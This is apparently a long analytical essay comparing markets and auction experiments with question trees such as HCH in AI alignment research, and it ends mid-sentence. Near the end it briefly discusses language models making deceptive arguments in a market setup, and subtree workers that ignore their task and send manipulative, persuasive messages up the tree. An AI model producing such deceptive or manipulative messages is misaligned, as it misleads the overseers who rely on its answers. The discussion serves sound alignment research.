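In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission held an auction that combined prices with central computation. The commission bought broadcasting rights back from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to mobile phone companies. Paul Milgrom, an economist who led the team advising on the design, describes the auction in *Discovering Prices* (2017).

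Stations that didn't sell had to move into a smaller set of channels, subject to more than two million restrictions that stopped pairs of stations from interfering by using the same or neighbouring channels. A price per channel couldn't have kept stations within these restrictions, because whether a station fits on a channel depends on which channels all the other stations use.

A much smaller example shows how the purchase worked. Three neighbouring stations all interfere with one another and only two channels are left, so the government has to buy out one station. Staying on air is worth 9 million dollars to the first station's owner, 6 million to the second and 4 million to the third, but only the owners know this. The government offers each owner 10 million to leave and then lowers the offer. At 9 million the first owner refuses, and a computer reserves a channel for that station. At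 6 million the second owner refuses and gets the other channel. The computer finds that the third station can't fit on either channel, so the offer to its owner stops falling and the government buys the station for 6 million. The government has bought the station that was worth least to its owner, without any owner having to state a value.

In the real auction, software ran this check each time before it lowered a station's offer. If it couldn't find a way to fit the station in, or ran out of time, the offer stayed the same. Checking whether a set of stations fits is a hard problem in general, like colouring a map with a limited number of colours, but the software nearly always finished in time. The method guarantees that the remaining stations fit, but not that the set of purchases is the cheapest possible.

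The station owners only had to understand their own business, and they revealed what they knew by how they responded to the falling offers. Engineers had worked out beforehand which stations could share which channels without interference. The software had the complete list of these restrictions, which no person could have kept in mind, but its only information about what the stations were worth came from the owners' refusals.

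### Which of these problems research resembles

Some research is like the tin example. A laboratory testing 500 compounds can divide them among its staff in almost any way because each result is useful by itself. If several approaches might solve a problem and one success is enough, the approaches are substitutes, and each extra one adds less than the one before.

Other research is more like items A and B. Suppose a worker in a question tree has two spare hours to give out. A proof would take both hours and is worth 3, but half a proof is worth nothing. A numerical check would take one hour and is worth 2. These numbers are the same as the two bidders', so no price per hour will assign both hours to the proof. This limits how well announcing a price per minute can ration time in a question tree. Hard questions probably often have this form, because a worker has to spend time understanding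 a subproblem before making progress on it, and two halves of an argument may be worthless separately.

Bidders in these examples also know what each item is worth to them, but a researcher often can't tell what a lemma is worth until the rest of the proof is finished. Researchers can't learn its worth from a selling price either, because, as Shalizi notes, scientists buy equipment and labour on markets but don't produce their research for sale.

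Formal mathematics comes closest to the spectrum auction. Once somebody has stated each lemma exactly, different workers can prove the lemmas separately and a program can check that everything fits together. Huiberts accepted OpenAI's result about the simplex method without looking at the proof, because it came with a certificate from the proof-checking language Lean. Few other subjects have such a checker, and even in mathematics somebody or something has to choose lemmas that are true and sufficient to prove the theorem.

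Nisan and Segal's theorem also applies to work that involves no selling. Suppose two teams are each writing half of a program and must agree on 40 yes-or-no design choices. Each team learns as it works how well its own half would run under each combination, so even if the teams began as copies of the same person, each now knows things the other doesn't. If all 40 choices can interact in any way, the teams may have to exchange about a trillion numbers to be sure of finding the best combination. If 37 of the choices each affect only one half, the team writing that half can settle them alone, and the teams need to discuss only the eight combinations of the other three. Someone has to design the program that way before either team starts.

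## Experiments on how much traders need to know, 1962–2025

The theorems on unstable prices and heavy communication requirements describe what can go wrong in a market. Measuring how often it does go wrong requires comparing what traders achieve with the best they could have achieved. Hayek thought no observer could know enough to make this comparison in the cases that matter, but experimenters can make it in a laboratory because they give the traders the facts.

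### Twenty-two people with numbered cards

The American economist Vernon Smith began running small markets with students in 1955. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reports on ten of them. In the first, 11 people were buyers of an imaginary good and 11 were sellers. Each buyer's card showed the most he could pay for one unit, and each seller's card showed the least he could accept. On both sides, the amounts ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Nobody could see anyone else's card. Smith asked traders to treat the difference between the amount on their card and the price as profit, although they received no money.

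In each trading period of five to ten minutes, anyone could raise a hand and call out a price, and anyone on the other side of the market could accept it. Those two traders then dropped out until the next period, when everyone started again with the same card as before. This format is a double auction, which the later experiment with Scarf's three goods also used.

Supply meets demand at $2.00, where six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell. If those twelve people trade, their profits total $7.50, the most this group can make. The rules don't guarantee that outcome. Smith points out that each buyer could have traded with the seller who held the same number, in which case 11 units would have been sold and nobody would have made a profit.

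| Period | Trades (6 predicted) | Average price ($2.00 predicted) | Typical distance from $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

Later experimenters usually report *efficiency*, the share of the possible gains that traders achieve. Smith's 1962 results are about prices, but efficiency can be calculated from his data for two of these periods. In the fifth period, only the right twelve people traded, so they achieved the full $7.50. In the fourth period, the same twelve traded, along with the buyer with the $1.75 card and the seller with the $2.25 card. The two extra traders cost the group 50 cents, which reduced efficiency to 93%.

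Each trader knew one number and heard what people called out. This is the first evidence in the debate about prices that meets the stricter standard for "solving" an allocation problem, because the goods went to the people who valued them most and this result was verified.

Prices approached the predicted level within three to six periods in eight of the ten tests. In one of the exceptions, every seller had a card for $3.10, which was also the predicted price. Sellers would have made no profit at that price, and prices stayed about 20 cents higher. When Smith repeated the test and paid traders real money, including five cents for every completed trade, all the trades in the third period were at $3.10.

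In the other exception, only sellers could name prices, as in a shop. This came to favour the buyers, though one might expect the opposite. In the first period, five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, well above the predicted $2.25, but then saw others pay as little as $2.00. They refused high offers from then on, and prices stayed below $2.25 until Smith let buyers name prices too.

Conditions in real markets rarely stay the same for several periods in a row, so Smith sometimes handed out new cards partway through an experiment. One class of graduate students had kept prices within 1% of the prediction for three periods. When demand then rose, the predicted price went up to $3.45, but the average price jumped to $3.68, and two sellers sold even though their costs should have kept them out of the market. The average fell to $3.52 in the next period. Other groups adjusted without overshooting.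 The periods after such a change are the closest the experiments come to Hayek's tin shortage, and their results were the least predictable.

In 1982 Smith named the general idea the "Hayek hypothesis". Albrecht, an economist who has extended this work, describes it as the claim that people can realise the gains from trade even if information is scattered among them, nobody directs the market, and traders don't simply take prices as given. In the 1982 paper, reprinted in 2010 as *Markets as Economizers of Information*, Smith complained that economics had many theories but few ways of testing them. He surveyed the existing laboratory markets and found strong support for the hypothesis.

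*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* looks for conditions under which prices fail to reach the predicted level. The experimenters chose values and costs that would give traders very unequal earnings at the predicted price. Prices still reached it, even when all traders could see each other's values and costs. Prices consistently missed it when the experimenters gave traders market power, the ability to move the price by holding back. Head office had the same problem when the first workshop deliberately ordered too little tin.

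### Traders who bid at random

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested whether Smith's results depended on clever trading by replacing the people with programs that bid at random. The programs had no memory, didn't learn and didn't try to make a profit. In one version, they could bid any amount. In the other, a budget rule stopped them from trading at a loss. Each buyer's program picked a random number between zero and the buyer's value, and each seller's program picked one between the seller's cost and a fixed upper limit. The budget rule alone raised efficiency close to 100%, about as high as with human traders.

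A simpler auction shows why the budget rule raises efficiency so much. Suppose one item is for sale, worth $10 to Anna and $4 to Ben. Each makes a single random bid, and the higher bid wins. If both can bid anything from zero to $10, each wins half the time, and the item creates $7 of value on average, an efficiency of 70%. Under the budget rule, Ben can't bid more than $4, so he wins only one time in five and efficiency rises to 88%.

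If Ben instead values the item at $9, he wins 45% of the time, but each win causes a loss of only $1. If he values it at $1, the loss is $9, but he wins only 5% of the time. Either way, the average loss is 45 cents and the efficiency is 95.5%. Because of the budget rule, the larger the loss from a mistake, the less often it happens. Efficiency is lowest when Ben values the item at $5, but it is still 87.5%.

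Each "zero intelligence" program still uses knowledge, because the limit it follows contains exactly the right private fact. The auction uses these limits to sort the traders.

The programs also need to know less because the auction gives them many chances to trade. After every trade, Gode and Sunder's auction cancels all outstanding bids and offers, and the remaining traders draw new ones, so a buyer with a high value who happened to bid low can bid again. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this rule and finds that the ban on losses is no longer enough to make the auction efficient. Traders who learn then do far better than traders who don't, whereas in the original design learning slightly reduced efficiency.

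### The shape of supply and demand

The computer scientist Dave Cliff found a different weakness. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) shows that when supply and demand are lopsided, random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium price, by a predictable amount. Cliff and Bruten argue that random traders seemed to find the right price in the earlier experiments only because of the particular markets Gode and Sunder had chosen. *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008) explains that trades happen in the range of prices where random bids and offers overlap. If that range is symmetrical around the equilibrium price, the average comes out right without any trader having worked it out.

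Suppose three buyers each value a good at $4 and five sellers each have a cost of $1. Two sellers will always be left over, so they should undercut the others until the price reaches $1. Random traders don't undercut anyone, and they trade at prices scattered between $1 and $4.

But three units still change hands, and the total gain is $9 whichever sellers make the sale, so the efficiency is 100%. Cliff and Bruten's objection is about prices, and Gode and Sunder's finding about efficiency still holds in a case like this one. The objection matters if other people use the price to make decisions, as people far away do with the price of tin in Hayek's account. Somebody who sees sales at $2.50 and could produce the good for $1.50 would build a factory, even though the market already has two more sellers than it needs.

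Cliff and Bruten's own traders, called ZIP ("zero-intelligence-plus"), need only slightly more intelligence. A ZIP seller adds a profit margin to its cost and adjusts the margin in response to other traders' deals. Suppose its cost is $2.00 and its margin is 50%, so it asks for $3.00. If another seller then gets $3.40, the ZIP seller raises its price by part of the difference, say 30%, and asks for $3.12. If another seller next accepts a bid of $2.80, it lowers its price to about $3.02. (The full version adds some randomness and smooths the changes.) This adjustment lets ZIP traders reach the equilibrium price in markets where random traders miss it, and their prices look much more like those of Smith's students.

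Such programs can outperform people. Cliff describes a 2001 experiment at IBM that put people and programs in the same auction. ZIP traders averaged 1.03 times the profit they should make at the equilibrium price, while people averaged 0.88 times. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, argues that traders' intelligence affects some market outcomes much more than others. On this evidence, efficiency in a simple double auction depends fairly little on traders' intelligence, and prices depend on it more.

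### Nine thousand classroom markets

Double auctions are popular in economics teaching, and the online platform MobLab has records of about 9,000 trading periods that instructors around the world ran with nearly identical instructions. In the most common set-up, five buyers and five sellers can each trade up to three units, and theory predicts 13 trades at a price between 110 and 114.

Prices behaved much as Smith found. The first trade averaged 15% above the predicted price, but the gap shrank to less than 2% by the end of a period. Efficiency averaged only 81.5%. It ranged from about 73% in England to 86% in Spain, and was under 70% in American community colleges. Most classes played only one or two periods, mostly without money at stake. Efficiency is statistically projected to reach about 92% after 25 periods, so inexperience explains some of the shortfall but probably not all.

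A little under half of the lost gains came from trades by people who should have stayed out of the market, and the rest came from profitable trades that nobody made. A market can therefore be quite wasteful even when its price is close to the prediction.

If traders bid at random, an unusually high price tends to come before a lower one, and the correlation between one price change and the next is about −0.5. Theories in which traders plan ahead predict zero or a positive correlation. The students' correlation was −0.46, so within a period their prices moved almost as if the students were bidding at random. But the range of prices narrowed from one period to the next, which doesn't happen with random traders. In markets with six or fewer players, the students also behaved more like traders who plan ahead.

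Each of these traders knew exactly what the good was worth to them, because it was printed on a card or a screen, whereas Hayek's canner has to work out what tin is worth from its costs and customers. The goods were also all alike, nobody needed two of them together, and nobody could buy a unit to resell it later. Laboratory markets perform much worse when people can speculate on an asset. So the experiments are strong evidence that traders need to know very little about each other, but they show little about how much traders must know about their own affairs, because the experimenters supplied that information.

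### Markets that answer a question

Some markets produce an answer, as a question tree is supposed to. On the Iowa Electronic Market, which the University of Iowa runs for research, people trade contracts whose value depends on the result of an election. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins and trades at 70 cents, the price is roughly a forecast of a 70% chance. When a single price combines many traders' private evidence, economists call it *information aggregation*. This is harder than allocation, because each trader has only part of the evidence about what the contract is worth.

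In 1988 Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder reported a test of whether prices can combine information held by different traders. The experimenters drew one of three states, X, Y or Z, and the value of a certificate depended on the state. If the state was X, they told some traders that it wasn't Y and the others that it wasn't Z. No trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together.

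Plott and Sunder ran three versions of this market. Prices combined the clues when a certificate paid every trader the same amount, and also when there were three certificates, each paying out in only one of the states. They did not do so reliably when a single certificate paid different amounts to different traders. Standard theory predicted success in all three versions.

Having a separate certificate for each state makes the inference easy. Suppose the state is X. Traders who know it isn't Y will sell Y certificates at almost any price. The others see the price of Y collapse, conclude that somebody knows the state isn't Y, and combine this with their own clue that it isn't Z. When there is only one certificate and it pays traders different amounts, a trader who sees a high price can't tell whether others know something or just earn more from the certificate. Traders have the same clues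 in both cases, but the choice of contract determines whether a price can convey them.

### What a price can compute

Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005), in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, studied mathematically which contracts work. In their model, each trader holds one private bit, a 0 or 1. A contract pays $1 if some statement about all the bits is true and nothing otherwise. In each round, every trader honestly bids what the contract is worth given her information. The average bid becomes the price, which all the traders see and use to update their beliefs before the next round.

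Suppose two traders each hold one bit, and all four combinations are equally likely. One contract pays $1 if at least one bit is 1. A trader who holds a 1 knows that it will pay, and bids $1. A trader who holds a 0 thinks the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and bids $0.50. A second contract pays $1 if exactly one bit is 1. Whichever bit a trader holds, the other bit has a one-half probability of being different, so both traders bid $0.50.

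| The two bits | First price, "at least one bit is 1" | First price, "exactly one bit is 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0 and 1 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | $1.00 | $0.50 |

For the first contract, the price after one round reveals the answer, which is no if the price is $0.50 and yes if it is higher. For the second, the price is the same in every row, so nobody learns anything or changes their bid, and the price stays at $0.50 forever. Yet the traders could find the answer immediately by telling each other their bits.

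Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that a contract's price is guaranteed to reach the right answer, whatever the traders believed at the start, if and only if the contract's statement is a *weighted threshold*. A statement is a weighted threshold if each bit can be given a fixed weight so that the statement is true exactly when the weights of the bits equal to 1 add up to at least 1. "At least one bit is 1" qualifies, with a weight of 1 for each bit. "Most of these three bits are 1" qualifies with weights of one half. "Exactly one of two bits is 1" doesn't qualify, because each weight would have to be at least 1 while their sum stayed below 1.

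The proof that threshold contracts work is by contradiction. Suppose that prices have stopped moving somewhere between $0 and $1. A known theorem implies that all traders then agree on the probability that the statement is true, even though they hold different bits. So knowing any one trader's bit does not change that probability. Among the remaining possible cases, each bit is therefore 1 equally often when the statement is true and when it is false, and the weighted sum of the bits has the same average in both groups. But the sum is at least 1 whenever the statement is true and below 1 whenever it is false, so the averages must differ. The price can therefore stop only at $0 or $1.

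For *n* traders this takes at most *n* rounds, because each price gives everybody one more equation about the bits. Some threshold contracts need about half that many, such as one on whether adding two binary numbers produces a final carry, when each trader holds one digit. The answer can depend on a chain of smaller carries, and each round may settle only one of them.

The failure is less common than it may sound. For a contract that isn't a weighted threshold, the theorem guarantees only that some starting beliefs defeat the market. Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 60%. For the "exactly one" contract, a trader holding a 1 now bids $0.40 and a trader holding a 0 bids $0.60. A price of $0.50 then means that the bits differ, and $0.40 or $0.60 means that they match, so the market works after one round. But if the probability were 50.1%, traders would have to detect price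 differences of a tenth of a cent to tell these cases apart. Feigenbaum and colleagues assume that traders see prices with unlimited precision, and leave open what happens when prices are noisy or beliefs are typical.

A market could also avoid the problem by trading a separate contract on each bit. But then somebody has to notice that the question splits into those bits and issue the right contracts. That takes the same sort of understanding that the sceptic expects at the top of a question tree.

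For this puzzle, a question tree works better than a market. The person at the top can ask each worker for their bit instead of relying on a price, which only averages opinions about the final answer. Once the bits are collected, the answer is obvious, whatever the statement is and whatever anyone believed beforehand. However, the person at the top has to know which bits matter and who holds them.

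### Problems where everyone has all the facts

A group may also fail to answer a question because the answer is too hard to work out, even if everyone has all the facts. Suppose a bag can carry 10 kilos. One item weighs 6 kilos and is worth $10, and two others weigh 5 kilos each and are worth $7 each. The 6-kilo item is worth the most, both in total and per kilo, but the best choice is to pack the other two, which are worth $14 together. With dozens of items this becomes an *NP-hard* problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

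A market could offer one contract per item, each paying $1 if the item belongs in the best possible bag. This splits the problem by item, but each piece can be as hard as the original, because a trader may have to solve the whole problem to be certain whether a single item belongs in the bag.

Such markets may still help by spreading hints. In *Markets as oracles*, Bossaerts, Fattinger and colleagues designed markets that significantly increased participants' chances of solving NP-hard problems. Crucial information spread among the participants without directly revealing the answer. This is encouraging for groups whose members each work on the whole problem and learn from one another, but workers in a question tree see only their own piece.

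### Who pays for the clues

Traders in the experiments get their clues for free. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if clues cost money, traders would have no reason to buy them when the price already reflected all the information they contained.

For example, a share that will turn out to be worth either $10 or nothing, with equal chances, trades at $5. A $50 research report reveals which. If nobody else has read the report, a trader who buys it can gain $5 per share, or $100 on 20 shares. If instead the price moves to the correct value as soon as she places an order, she gains nothing on the shares and loses the $50, so nobody will buy the report. But then the price no longer reflects the report's contents, and buying it becomes profitable again.

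Traders will pay for information only if the price reveals just part of what they learn. A trader who spends $50 on information breaks even if she can trade ten shares at a gain of $5 each before the price moves. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random changes in supply hide some of the information, because other traders can't tell whether the price rose because of news or by chance. So when information is costly, prices must stay wrong by enough that the traders who correct them can recover what they spent on it.

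Economists have shown that perfectly rational traders who don't mind risk would never trade with each other just to profit from their information, since an offer to sell is a sign that the seller knows something. Feigenbaum and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring everyone in their model to trade in every round.

Traders can also rely on others to find the right price. Cliff describes a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in which more than 30 trading programs competed for shares of $10,000. The winner, a very simple program by Todd Kaplan, did nothing until the best bid and the best offer were close together or time was nearly up, and then took the deal if it was profitable. Because it relies on other programs to find the price, it does badly against copies of itself, which all wait.

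A question tree assigns the work of finding things out, so nobody needs an incentive to do it. But it has no reward like the $100 a trader earns for being right when everyone else is wrong.

### Language models trading on beliefs

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tests a form of market using two copies of the same language model. The market maker reads a claim and gives its reasoning and a probability between 0 and 1 that the claim is true. The trader then writes the argument it predicts will move this probability the most. The market maker gives a new judgment in light of the argument, and the cycle repeats. It ends after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other.

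Gho and colleagues ran this with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. On average, the Qwen models' accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set. The GPT models gained less than 3 points at most and lost 1 point on questions about justice. The Llama models gained 5 points on a test of common misconceptions and about 1 point or less on the other sets.

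Results varied widely around the averages. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters gained about 14 points across the five question sets, while the smallest Qwen model gained almost nothing. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 pairings of a model with a question set. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues suggest that small models can't make good use of the arguments and that large ones have less room to improve or are too sure of their first answer. This explanation fits the Qwen family better than the Llama family, where the largest model had the biggest single gain, of 17 points.

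All these gains are measured against the market maker's own first answer. By the end, the model has read up to nine arguments and reconsidered after each one, so the gain might come from the extra thinking rather than from trading. Testing this would require having the same model reconsider its answer ten times alone. Gho and colleagues also compare the market with a debate between AI systems, and report accuracy up to 8% higher for the market. They add that debate sometimes produced the larger improvement over its own starting point.

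It is also barely a market, since there is only one trader, who has nothing to buy or sell, and the "price" is the market maker's opinion. Plott and Sunder's traders each had a clue that others lacked, whereas two copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so there is no dispersed knowledge for a price to combine. The trader's task is to move the probability as far as possible in either direction, whether or not that brings it closer to the truth. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage deceptive arguments, and they tested only models that took part in good faith.

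## The dispute over HCH and human institutions, 2016–2022

Nobody can build HCH, the endless tree of copies that Christiano described in 2016, so people who disagree about it have had to argue from things that resemble it. Volunteers can play the copies for an hour. A bureaucracy sends questions down and reports up, as HCH does. A market is arranged quite differently, but it works without anyone understanding the whole.

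### A relay for programmers

Buck Shlegeris (2017) thought Christiano's ideas might make a fun game. The first player gets a hard programming problem by email, works on it for ten minutes, and then emails a second player who has never seen it. The game goes on until somebody solves the problem. His example, from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles for programmers, was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes, including itself. The digits of the cube 41,063,625, for instance, can form three cubes, including itself. Shlegeris didn't know how to solve the puzzle, and gave himself a 75% chance of managing it in five hours.

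Before anyone had played, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person, which meant over 250 hours and 1,500 players. His intuition was that the relay would never finish unless one player could solve the whole puzzle in under ten minutes. With an easier puzzle, the fifth player might ignore the first four and solve it alone.

The puzzle suggests why. The trick is to sort the digits of each cube, so that 41,063,625, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125 all become 01234566. A short program can label the first 10,000 cubes this way and look for five with the same label. A player who thinks of this can finish almost immediately and has little use for notes from 40 players who didn't.

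*Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports the results of the game, which Ought ran from September to November 2018. The 103 volunteers shared a document and a code editor and started on 40 Project Euler problems, each of which would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. They spent 48 hours and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of one wrong line of code, which was still there when the last player finished because ten minutes wasn't long enough to find it.

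The relay solved four of the 40 problems, but 48 hours spread over 40 problems is only 72 minutes each, or about seven turns. A relay half as fast as one person could also have left most of them unsolved. The 41-player chain is stronger evidence against factored cognition, since it had almost seven hours, more than four times the longest solo estimate. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) for December adds that some players couldn't have solved these problems alone either, which makes it hard to tell how many failures came from splitting up the work. Ought ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

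One player, commenting on the write-up, recalls opening a ten-page document and sometimes needing the entire turn to read what others had tried. The player made good progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which somebody could write without understanding the rest. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

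### The same thing with a tree

In a relay, each person can read all the earlier work, and nobody has to split the problem. Ought also tested real question trees, using its software Mosaic, which it had released by the July *Progress update* (2018). In the last two months of 2018, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations met online for an hour about once a week. They mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A worker saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or ask subquestions. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way.

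Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, but suspected that the experiments hadn't yet reached the hard part.

Mosaic gave each question a time budget, and a worker who asked a subquestion could pass on part of it. The participants never settled whether a worker with time left over should use it or return it for others to use. Economists would recognise this as the tin problem, with time as the scarce resource. Ought had also planned to have human managers assign the work, but this proved harder than expected, and it used software instead.

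In principle, a question tree can carry out any computation. Derek Elkins, a programmer at Ought, showed this with the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. Elkins answered questions about how to evaluate two short expressions, and the software stored the answers as rules. Those rules were enough to evaluate every other expression automatically. But Elkins already knew a complete procedure for evaluating expressions and only had to break it into questions. The dispute over HCH is about problems for which nobody has such a procedure.

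### Wentworth's infinite bureaucracy

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*. He warns that the post is deliberately one-sided and that he doesn't endorse all of it on reflection. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and asks why anyone would expect it to work, given how bureaucracies usually perform. The standard answer is that everyone in HCH is honestly trying to help. Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are too. He thinks good intentions don't make up for organisations' shortage of people who can coordinate specialists and translate between them.

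Wentworth also passes on a participant's account of the relay, in which the shared document was mostly useless and people kept repeating work. Then one player, supposedly often the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thinks this basically matches the official write-up, but only part of it does. Goldhaber and Evans describe messy notes and few solutions, but they don't report that lone players solved the problems, and Prize Strings is an example of the opposite. If the story is true, it is very close to what Shah had predicted.

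Most of Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary work. For example, a business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would get a better contract than the two of them together. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to close this gap, but they haven't found a general way to do it.

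Another commenter, who had worked on hardware, describes teams of ten in which everyone constantly explained things to everyone else. They needed to because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, and only someone who knew about both would notice. The commenter is sure that the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred, each spending a tenth of the time.

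An objection is that large companies accomplish a great deal. One commenter pointed out that nearly all start-ups that sell for over $100 million have more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that a hundred people can always match one person by letting that person do the work, so comparing output proves little. Factored cognition requires a group to succeed when nobody in it does a large share of the thinking. He also mentioned Instagram, which he recalled having 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

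### What the sceptics grant about markets

The sceptics in the thread accept that markets factor some problems well. One comment says that basically any competitive market with lots of interchangeable products corresponds to a good way of splitting up some production problem, and that production lines do too. Wentworth likewise calls assembly lines an existence proof. The sceptics therefore concede most of what the pencil example can establish, which is that some hard problems get solved without anyone understanding the whole.

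The sceptics doubt that decomposition is general enough to solve alignment. With a question tree, workers would have to split the problem, then split each of its parts, and so on. A single part that people can't split without missing something crucial could ruin the result. If a project contains 500 subproblems, workers have a 99% chance of splitting each one correctly, and every split has to succeed, the project has less than a 1% chance of success.

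This calculation depends heavily on whether anyone notices a bad split. Suppose workers always notice, and each subproblem has a second, independent way to split it that also works 99% of the time. Then both splits fail for only one subproblem in 10,000, and the project succeeds about 95% of the time. The sceptic's argument therefore requires bad splits that workers don't notice. The film reviews suggest that such failures exist, since the judges missed a gap between subclaims that each looked fine.

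### Do shared interests remove the problem?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that Wentworth was applying intuitions from human institutions to HCH, which differs from them in two important ways. Real people have different interests, even if most of them are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so organisations have to economise on them, whereas HCH can always add another copy.

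Dai drew on economic theories of why firms exist and why monopolies do harm, which assume that the participants want different things. Without that assumption, Dai argued, all or most of the inefficiencies in these theories disappear. It would then be hard to explain why anybody works for a large hierarchical firm instead of selling their services on the open market. If conflicting goals cause the inefficiencies, and the copies in HCH have no such conflict, then bad experiences with bureaucracies are weak evidence about HCH.

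Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. He thought a major limit on organisations was *credit assignment*, or working out which of many contributions caused a success or failure. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives, but Wentworth argued that people also need the information. People learn from prices what is worth producing, and they need to know that even if they all share one goal.

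Dai is partly right. When the first workshop ordered too little tin in order to push down the price, the company lost money purely because of a conflict of interest, and honest copies of one person wouldn't do that. But the company needed a price for tin even when both workshops were honest. Coase's costs of using a market also include finding out what the prices are, which takes effort even when nobody's interests conflict.

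Wentworth added that he knew of no mathematics showing that a group with a shared goal would end up using prices internally. Nisan and Segal's theorem about supporting prices comes close, because it also holds for honest participants who know different things. The copies in HCH meet that condition once they have worked on different subquestions. They don't have to pay each other or call the numbers they exchange "prices".

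### The house that priced infections

A commenter who worked at Lightcone, which runs the forum where much of this argument took place, gave two examples of prices among people who trusted each other. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the commenter's housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a tax. Each person could do anything, but had to estimate the risk in microcovids, each a one-in-a-million chance of infection, and pay the house a dollar per microcovid.

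The housemates calculated the dollar by multiplying the value each of them put on their life by the expected loss of life from an infection, dividing by a million, and adding up the results. If five people each value their life at $10 million and expect to lose 2% of that from an infection, each contributes 20 cents, for a total of a dollar. Someone invited to a dinner that carries 60 microcovids goes if it is worth $60 to her, and pays that amount. According to the commenter, the housemates trusted one another to report risks honestly, and the tax still saved an enormous amount of negotiation.

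The other example came from Lightcone's office, where someone who wanted a colleague to stay late or move desks would often ask for a price. Sometimes the price was far higher than expected, because the request had a downside that the person asking hadn't thought of.

These cases support Wentworth on the disputed question of whether prices help people who already want the same thing. They show less about coordination without global understanding, because somebody had to understand how one person's infection endangers the others before the house could set its tax. The risks were also unusually easy to price. As participants in a related discussion noted, small probabilities add up, so one microcovid costs about the same whenever somebody incurs it. The tax would work badly for anything like items A and B, which are worth much more together. Pricing the risks also still required some judgment,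 as when another group house decided not to charge for essential trips such as collecting prescriptions.

### Unlimited free labour

Dai didn't dispute that prices had saved the housemates time. Working out what an action costs other people may take a lot of work, but HCH has an unlimited supply of free labour to do it. Dai, who was sceptical about HCH for other reasons, wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited labour wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

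One possible answer is that labour is free but each worker's attention is limited. In Ought's example, a worker has 15 minutes and up to 100 assistants. If she uses all of them and spends all her time reading their answers, she has nine seconds for each. Another copy can summarise the answers for her, but it has to guess which details matter to a question it may not have seen in full. Adding more workers below her doesn't give her more time to read. The tree can overcome this limit only if somebody finds a good way to summarise, which is again a problem of how the parts fit together.

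Wentworth himself replied that he had seen start-ups of about 20 people have plenty of coordination problems even though nearly everybody seemed to want the same thing. He also doubted that copies of a person would be free of office politics. People tend by reflex to hide evidence against their own answers and to blame somebody else's subquestion when a result is wrong, and an exact imitation would have the same reflexes.

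Shah had other reasons to think human bureaucracies were a poor guide. Typical employees don't seem committed to the organisation's goals, while an AI trained for a task might be. Every human employee has to be taught a careful procedure for working together, but a single model can be given it once and then copied as many times as needed. A tree of workers could also become enormous. If each worker asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a tree of 2^100, or about 10^30, workers.

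Wentworth accepted the argument about procedures, and added that if HCH depends on that argument, testing such procedures on people should be a high priority. The relay gives the argument some support, because its players had agreed on hardly anything beforehand and Shah suspected they could have done much better with a plan. Wentworth gave no weight to size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he thought anyone who expects this to reverse at 10^30 workers needs a reason. Shah granted that size is a reason for optimism only if larger trees do at least slightly better than smaller ones, an improvement that has to come from the other differences.

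### Errors that persuade

Wentworth's most distinctive worry is that bad answers can spread up a large tree. Suppose a worker far down ignores its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping, the worker above may pass it on, and so may the next one, without anyone intending harm. In a big enough tree, many such messages compete for attention, and those that reach the top are the ones people find hardest not to pass on, whether or not they are true.

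A little arithmetic shows when this gets dangerous. Say every worker has 100 assistants, one answer in a million at the bottom is a message of this kind, and each reader who sees one falls for it with probability *q*. With *d* levels below the top, the expected number that persuade every reader, the person at the top included, is

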